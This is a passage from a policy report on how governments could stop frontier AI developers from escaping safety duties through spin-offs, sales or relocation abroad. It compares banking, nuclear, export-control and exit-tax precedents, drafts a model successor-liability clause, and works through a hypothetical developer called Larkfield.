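The Federal Reserve responded in 2014 by requiring any foreign bank with at least $50 billion in American assets outside its branches to put nearly all its American subsidiaries under one intermediate holding company by July 2016. That company had to meet American capital rules whether or not it owned a bank, so the regulator did not have to prove why either bank had reorganised.

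The rule had practical effects. In 2018, the Federal Reserve objected to the capital plan of Deutsche Bank's new American holding company because of weaknesses in how it managed and planned its capital. But the new structure excluded branches, so a bank could still shift some business into them. The rule also came more than three years after Barclays' move, and compliance took another two. Frontier developers might release several generations of models in that time.

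Section 117 of the Dodd-Frank Act was quicker because Congress wrote it before any company had left the Federal Reserve's supervision. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies during the 2008 crisis, and could have escaped that supervision by giving up their banks. Section 117, nicknamed the "Hotel California" provision, covers companies that had at least $50 billion in assets on January 1, 2010 and had taken part in the government's main bank rescue programme. If one of them stops being a bank holding company, the Federal Reserve continues to supervise it and any successor.

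A company covered by the Dodd-Frank Act's successor rule can appeal to a council of financial regulators. In 2018 the council released Zions, a regional bank that had merged its holding company into its bank. The appeal makes an otherwise permanent status easier to defend, because a company that no longer poses the risk can ask to be released. A safety law could similarly list today's large frontier developers, keep them and their successors covered, and let a regulator release those that had stopped frontier work.

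American chip controls show how a rule can also follow the activity. Since November 2023, the United States has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has its ultimate parent there, wherever the buyer is. Quartz (2026) reported doubts about whether Chinese companies' operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to buy advanced chips. In May 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that the requirement still applied to such subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

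The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, covers data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Whether chips need a licence can therefore depend on whom a data centre serves, and not only on who owns it. If a Malaysian company owns a data centre and rents it to a Chinese developer, a rule about the buyer's parent would not cover it, but this rule could. Someone still has to find out who the customers are and decide how much computing power is "significant", but neither question depends on motive.

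Exempting existing arrangements can leave a gap. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the May guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they already had until further notice, but did not define the term. An AI law that exempted existing models in the same way could leave the most widely used models uncovered for years.

### A model clause

The following clause is written for New York's act but would need few changes for use elsewhere. It relies mainly on facts and uses purpose only as a fallback.

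1. **Successors.** A person becomes a frontier developer of a frontier model on acquiring ownership of its weights or exclusive rights to them. A person that offers the model to others also becomes one if it was an affiliate of the model's developer at any time in the previous three years. The new developer owes every duty under this Act for that model. The previous developer's duties continue until the new one accepts them in a filing with the Office.
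2. **Size.** A developer's revenue includes what anyone earns by selling access to its frontier models. Until the end of the third calendar year after a separation, it also includes the revenue of the developer's former affiliates.
3. **Performance and payment.** This paragraph applies to a developer's affiliates, and to those that were affiliates in the three years before a violation or harm, if they trained, owned or sold the model or held more than half the shares of a company that did. They are jointly and severally liable for penalties under this Act and for damages caused by the model. A court may order any of them to perform a duty that the developer has not performed.
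4. **Avoidance.** If a transaction would end or reduce a duty while substantially the same people continue the same work, this Act applies without regard to the transaction. This does not apply if the companies prove a substantial reason for the transaction's form, other than that effect.
5. **Weights.** "Weights" include copies and versions made by further training. Storing weights for someone else, or obtaining weights that a developer has released to the public, does not by itself make a person a developer.

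The first paragraph gives the buyer its own duties. A bankruptcy court can often sell assets free of claims against the old owner, but a buyer would still become a developer on the day it took the weights. A small company that bought an old model would normally owe only the basic duties, because the second paragraph adds revenue from the model and from former affiliates, but not an unrelated seller's revenue.

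The third paragraph is the most contentious. It removes much of the protection that limited liability gives a group, so the group's lenders would charge more. It does not cover passive minority investors, such as the owner of 27% of Larkfield, because they could otherwise owe billions for a model they had no part in building. Legislators who thought joint liability for damages went too far could limit the paragraph to penalties and court orders and still close the gaps in coverage.

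### The spun-off research company under the clause

This example again uses the split of July 1, 2027. The licence fee is $400 million a year, the seller's customers pay $2 billion a year, and the companies have no common controller.

| | New York's current act | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Research company, if it is the new one | Owes only the basic duties, unless its former affiliates' revenue counts | Large from the day of the split |
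| Seller's duties for the next model, if research moved out | Probably none, because it only licenses the model | The fuller duties, if it first offers the model before July 2030 |
| Seller, if it is the new company | Not a frontier developer | A large frontier developer of the models it sells |
| Research company, if it is the original corporation | Large until the end of 2028 | Large as long as its models earn more than $500 million a year |
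| $10 billion in harm in 2029 | Victims can usually collect only from the company at fault | Victims can collect from both companies |

Under these rules, the research company's revenue would no longer depend on the licence fee. Until the end of 2030, it would include everything the company's former affiliates earn, and after that it would still include the $2 billion that customers pay for its models. The seller would also have its own duty to report incidents, so the research company's late discovery of a problem would no longer excuse late reporting.

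Larkfield might well avoid the fourth paragraph by proving that investors wanted shares in a company that did only research. The first three paragraphs would still apply, because they do not depend on why Larkfield split. The fourth covers arrangements that the first three miss, such as two companies each doing part of a training run so that neither uses 10^26 operations, or a former affiliate distilling the model into a smaller one. In those cases Larkfield would have to explain why it arranged the work that way.

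The three-year limits are a compromise, since a longer period would protect victims better but burden companies that had become genuinely independent. If the seller first offered a new model in August 2030, it would not become that model's developer, and a victim harmed by the model could not use the third paragraph to collect from the seller. The research company's own duties would continue, so New York would depend on the licence to make the seller pass on what it learned about incidents.

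## Exit taxes, bonds, notice and approval

The model clause takes effect after a company has reorganised, when it may have few assets left within a regulator's reach. Before the company leaves, a government can also tax the departure, hold a bond until the danger has passed, demand advance notice, or require an official's approval.

### How an exit tax works

Countries usually tax an asset's rise in value only when the owner sells it. If a developer built a model in France and moved it abroad before selling it, France could lose the tax on a gain that arose there. An exit tax treats the move as a sale.

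The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2016/1164* (2016) requires member states to have an exit tax. Under Article 5, a company that moves its tax residence, its assets or a branch's business abroad owes tax on the market value of the assets at exit, less their value for tax purposes. The tax applies only to the extent that the state loses its right to tax those assets.

A company that moves within the EU can pay the exit tax in instalments over five years. So can a company that moves to Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, if that country has agreed to help collect the tax. The state it leaves may charge interest, and may ask for a guarantee if there is a real risk that the company won't pay. The balance falls due at once if the company sells the assets, goes bankrupt or moves on to a country outside this group. A company that moves straight to the United States has no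 right to instalments.

American law focuses on transfers of property. A company can normally transfer property to another company it controls, in exchange for shares, without paying tax. Section 367 of the tax code generally denies this tax-free treatment if the recipient is foreign. OpenJurist's *26 USC 367* treats a transfer of intangible property, such as patents and software, as a sale in return for yearly payments that depend on how productive the property turns out to be. The American company owes tax on those payments even if it never receives them.

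Model weights would probably count as intangible property. Since 2018 the definition has also covered goodwill and a "workforce in place", so a developer that transferred its research team along with its weights could owe tax on the value of both.

### Fifteen years of argument over Facebook's price

An exit tax requires estimating the price of something that nobody has sold. The case over Facebook's dealings with its Irish subsidiary shows how far apart two such estimates can be. It arose under section 482, which governs prices within a corporate group, but which also requires payment "commensurate with the income" from the property.

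In September 2010 Facebook gave the subsidiary rights to its existing technology, its brand and its relationships with users and advertisers everywhere outside the United States and Canada. The two companies also agreed to share the cost of developing future technology. The U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025) records these values for what the American company had contributed:

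| Valuation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Facebook's own, used for its 2010 taxes | $6.3 billion |
| Facebook's main expert, first report | $8.619 billion |
| The same expert, at trial | $5.915 billion to $6.369 billion |
| The tax authority's expert | $19.945 billion |
| The court's estimate, using the authority's method with corrected inputs | $7.786 billion |

Most of the gap came from a few assumptions. The court accepted the authority's method, which discounts expected future profits to a present value, but changed its inputs. It left out forecast revenue from untested sources and used a discount rate of 17.7%. It also allowed the Irish company a higher return on its advertising sales. The judge was skeptical of the experts on both sides because he or she thought they were arguing for their clients.

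The $7.786 billion was an estimate because the court left the exact figure to later calculations. Five months later, Meta and the IRS were still disputing how to do those calculations, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Meta, IRS Spar Over Proposed Transfer Pricing Models in Tax Case* (2025).

The tax authority has also tried to avoid relying on forecasts by using a "periodic adjustment", which revalues an old transfer based on what the property went on to earn. Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Fights $16 Billion Deficiency on Heels of Tax Court Ruling* (2025) reports that Meta, formerly Facebook, is contesting a $16 billion bill for 2017 to 2019. This could be the first such adjustment since Congress provided for them in 1986, according to TaxProf Blog's *Facebook Decision Enables IRS to Seek Commensurate With Income Enforcement Against Meta* (2025). Hindsight gives a better estimate of what the property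 was worth, but a company can't know what it owes until years after the transfer.

### What Larkfield might pay to move its model

Suppose Larkfield moves its model to a new Irish subsidiary, and American law imposes an immediate exit charge like the EU's, at the federal corporate rate of 21%. Larkfield has already deducted the cost of training, so the model's value for tax purposes is zero. Larkfield expects the model to earn $500 million in profit next year. Both valuations below use the Tax Court's discount rate.

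| | Low valuation | High valuation |
|---|---|---|
| What Larkfield transfers | The weights alone | The weights, the research team and the customer relationships |
| Expected profit | $500 million, then $200 million, then nothing | $500 million, growing by 10% a year indefinitely |
| Present value | $569 million | $6.49 billion |
| Charge at 21% | $120 million | $1.36 billion |

Larkfield would argue for the low figure because new models quickly replace old ones. The tax authority would reply that Larkfield will build its next model with the same people and methods. A small change in the discount rate also affects the charge. At a rate of 15%, the high valuation rises to $10 billion and the charge to $2.1 billion.

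Section 367's yearly payments would avoid much of this argument. If all the profit counted as income from the model, Larkfield would owe $105 million for the first year and $42 million for the second, and more if the model lasted longer than expected. But the authority would have to track the model's earnings abroad for as long as the model stayed useful.

### Why a tax is a poor substitute for a safety duty

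An exit charge makes moving more expensive, so it can stop some avoidance. Escaping today's disclosure rules would save Larkfield about $5.8 million a year, so even the low charge would cancel more than twenty years of savings. Escaping a compulsory six-month delay before each release would save it about $306 million a year, enough to recover the low charge in under five months and the high charge in about four and a half years.

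An exit tax achieves its purpose even if the company pays and leaves, because the treasury has the money it would otherwise have lost. But a safety duty is meant to protect people from harm, and a payment to the treasury doesn't make them safer. A legislature could set the charge at the expected harm, such as $200 million for a 2% chance of $10 billion in damage, but nobody can estimate that chance reliably for a frontier model.

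The charge would also fall on the wrong companies. It rises with a model's commercial value, so a popular and fairly harmless model would cost a great deal to move, while an experimental model that was good at designing pathogens but had no customers might cost almost nothing. A developer can also send a copy of the weights abroad and keep the original where it is, in which case a tax authority might reasonably decide that nothing had left.

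### Bonds and insurance

A bond secures the duty itself. The company finds a bank or insurer, called a surety, that promises to pay the regulator if the company doesn't perform the duty. The regulator can then use the money to hire someone else to do the work.

Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post a bond before getting a mining permit, and the bond must cover what the state would spend to restore the land. A company gets the last of its bond back only after new vegetation has survived for at least five years, or ten in dry regions. The weak point has been "self-bonding", which lets a company that appears financially strong rely on its own promise. Three large self-bonded companies, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016, which is when regulators most needed money guaranteed by a third party.

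Owners of nuclear power stations similarly have to guarantee the cost of dismantling them, usually by paying into a fund they don't control, so that the money is available even if the owner becomes insolvent.

A bond would suit safety duties with a predictable cost. Suppose Larkfield had to keep a team reporting incidents and answering regulators for five years after it left. At $5 million a year, the bond would be $25 million. If a surety charged 2% a year, Larkfield would pay it $500,000 a year. If Larkfield stopped doing the work, the regulator could use the bond to hire a contractor. The contractor would need access to the model and its records, so the law would have to guarantee that access.

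Catastrophic harm is much harder to cover. No surety has the claims history to price a $10 billion loss from an AI model. The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by combining private insurance with a shared fund. Each reactor site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, all reactor operators can owe roughly $160 million for each reactor they run, which comes to about $15 billion across more than 90 reactors. Ten frontier developers paying $160 million each would raise only $1.6 billion. They could afford larger contributions, but each would then owe more for harm caused by its rivals, including those whose safety it trusts least.

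It is also unclear when a regulator should release the bond. An inspector can see whether grass is growing on an old mine, but a withdrawn model is still dangerous if somebody has stolen a copy, and a model with public weights may stay in use indefinitely. A fixed period, such as five years after the developer stops offering the model, would be arbitrary but workable.

### Duties that continue after departure

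The owner of an American nuclear reactor still has responsibilities after shutting it down, because the licence stays in force, even past its expiry date, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) terminates it. An AI law could similarly require a developer to continue reporting incidents, keeping records and warning users about each model it has released until a regulator agrees that the model is no longer in significant use.

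The state laws partly prevent companies from escaping safety obligations by restructuring, because a company that has trained a frontier model permanently remains a frontier developer. New York also requires a developer that removes sensitive information from a published safety document to keep the full version for five years. But the more extensive duties lapse when the developer's revenue falls far enough, and none of these laws names anyone to take over the records if the developer dissolves.

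A continuing duty is useful only if the regulator can enforce it against a company that has left, so it works best alongside a bond. If Larkfield had no staff or money in the United States, it could ignore a letter from New York's regulator, but it could not stop the surety from paying.

### Notice and New York's ownership filing

Advance notice puts little burden on a company and gives a regulator time to act, but it is hard to decide what should require notice. Developers routinely copy weights between data centres, so a rule covering every transfer would produce more filings than the regulator could handle. It would be better to require notice, perhaps 60 days ahead, when someone outside the corporate group is to receive a full copy of unreleased weights or the power to decide how a model is used.

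New York's disclosure statement is the closest thing in current law. A large frontier developer must file it before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* requires the statement to list the developer's trading names, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, three people the regulator can contact, and the owners of 5% or more of a private developer or 50% or more of a public one. The regulator publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

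The list of owners is useful for a private company. OpenAI, for example, would have to name its foundation and Microsoft. For a public company such as Anthropic, the list may reveal nothing, because neither Amazon nor Google owns close to 50%. The founders' company has a narrow majority of the votes on general matters, but the act doesn't specify whether an "interest" means votes or a share of the value. A private founder with 4% of the shares and most of the votes could stay off the list for the same reason.

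The filing also leaves out most of the relationships that matter when a company splits. Developers do not have to list their affiliates, and a licence like the one between Larkfield's two halves would not appear because it transfers no ownership. Developers also do not have to give advance notice of a sale, since they could probably renew the statement on the day it happens. A company that is no longer large does not have to file.

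New York could fix much of this without a new law, because the statement must contain whatever information the Department of Financial Services requires. The department could require developers to disclose voting rights, affiliates and any contract that funds training. It can also consider further reporting rules that would help safety and transparency. That power might be enough to support a requirement for advance notice, although a developer could object that the legislature had already decided when developers must file. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country".

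### Approval of a new owner

Notice gives a regulator information, but it still needs a legal ground to stop a transfer. An approval rule supplies one. American law uses three versions:

| Field | What the rule requires | What it would miss at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | A buyer gives 60 days' notice before taking control, and can go ahead unless the regulator objects | A licence or a move of staff that leaves control unchanged |
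| Nuclear licences | Nobody can transfer a licence, directly or through a change of control, without the NRC's written consent | Little, if the law treated a model as the equivalent of a licence |
| Foreign investment | A federal committee reviews foreign takeovers for risks to national security, and the president can block or undo them | A sale to an American buyer, and probably a new Bermuda parent with mostly American shareholders |

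The nuclear version fits best because a transfer can't go ahead just because the regulator hasn't responded, and because it covers indirect transfers. The NRC asks whether the new owner has the money and technical ability to run the plant safely. A regulator considering Larkfield's spin-off could ask the same of the research company, and could refuse consent until the company selling the model accepted a duty to report incidents. OpenAI accepted safety terms in a similar position, but only because charity law happened to give two attorneys general a say.

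An approval rule needs officials who can judge a developer's safety work, and few governments have many such officials. It would also delay harmless deals. A legislature could limit both problems by requiring approval only for deals involving models above a set level of capability, and by setting a deadline for the decision. An approval rule wouldn't cover a developer that kept the same owners and gradually moved its work abroad, so it doesn't replace a requirement to give notice of weight transfers.

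### Constitutional and treaty limits

EU treaties let companies establish themselves in any member state. In a case about a trust whose trustees moved abroad, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion of Advocate General* accepts exit taxes in principle, since a country need not give up tax on a gain that arose there. But the charge must be proportionate. In *National Grid Indus* (2011), the court held that the Netherlands could set the amount of tax when a company left for Britain, then a member state, but could not demand immediate payment. That ruling helps explain why Article 5 provides for payment in instalments.

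A member state would struggle to justify a safety charge on a move within the EU. If a developer moved from France to Ireland, the EU AI Act would bind it as before, so France would lose no protection that the charge could make up for.

The US Constitution's commerce clause stops states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it excessively. A state charge that fell only on companies leaving for another state would be very vulnerable to challenge under that clause. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona order that would have made a grower pack its melons in the state. The court was especially suspicious of laws that require companies to do work in the state when they could do it more efficiently elsewhere.

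Requiring state approval for takeovers is also legally risky. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required 20 days' notice of a takeover offer and let a state official block it, even when the target was chartered in another state. An AI approval rule would serve a stronger public purpose than shareholder protection, but a state would be wise to limit it to models used within its borders. Duties tied to local sales are safer. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states.

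Even New York's existing act may be challenged in court. Bradford Newman, a partner at Eversheds Sutherland, told Cybersecurity Law Report that a federal lawsuit was "almost guaranteed", and he expected the plaintiffs to argue that the act burdens interstate commerce. A disclosure rule that treats local and outside developers alike should survive that argument more easily than an exit charge would.

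Congress could impose an exit charge without violating the commerce clause, but the export clause forbids it from taxing goods exported from any state. Courts have not decided whether model weights sent over a network count as goods, so an income tax like the one under section 367 is safer than a fee for each export.

The Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes private property, but an exit charge is not automatically a taking. In *Connolly* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld the sums that employers owe when they withdraw from a shared pension plan. But in *Eastern Enterprises* (1998), it struck down a law that made a company pay for retired miners' health care decades after it had left the coal business. Four justices called this a taking, and a fifth objected to its retroactive effect. A legislature should therefore announce a bond or continuing duty before developers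 train the models it covers, because applying one to models released years ago would risk a lawsuit.

### Whether exit charges keep companies away

Critics of exit charges object that founders who expect to pay when they leave may never set up in the jurisdiction. Investors may also value a company less if it needs permission to sell itself or has money tied up in a bond. The loss would be hard to see, because nobody can count the laboratories that would have opened there without these rules.

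Evidence on exit taxes is thin. *ATAD through Taxation Omnibus Lenses* (Xygka, Valério and de Lillo, 2026) describes the European Commission's evaluation of the 2016 Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive. The evaluation found that tax avoidance had fallen since the directive was introduced, and estimated companies' one-off compliance costs at €25 billion to €27 billion. Both findings cover the whole directive, which also limits interest deductions and taxes some foreign subsidiaries' profits, so neither isolates the exit tax. The Commission proposed changes to several of the directive's rules in June 2026, but Xygka and colleagues list none to the exit tax. According to IBFD's *European Commission Adopts Tax Simplification Package*, the Commission also proposed letting more cross-border reorganisations go ahead without immediate tax, which suggests that it takes the cost of moving seriously.

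American pension plans offer a closer parallel. Employers have been reluctant to join shared plans because they might have to pay for shortfalls that arose before they joined. In response, the federal pension insurer has approved arrangements that keep a new employer's liability separate from those earlier shortfalls. A safety bond should likewise cover only the developer's own models.

How much a rule deters entry also depends on what triggers it. If California charged developers for leaving, Larkfield's next competitor could avoid the charge by starting in Texas. A bond required of everyone who offers a frontier model in California would cost a Texas company as much as a California one, so it would give nobody a reason to start elsewhere. The bond could still keep out a small laboratory. A $25 million bond is trivial for Larkfield but exceeds the annual revenue of a laboratory that earns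 $20 million a year, and a surety might demand most of the $25 million in cash. The regulator could reduce the bond for a laboratory with few users and raise it as more people came to depend on its model.
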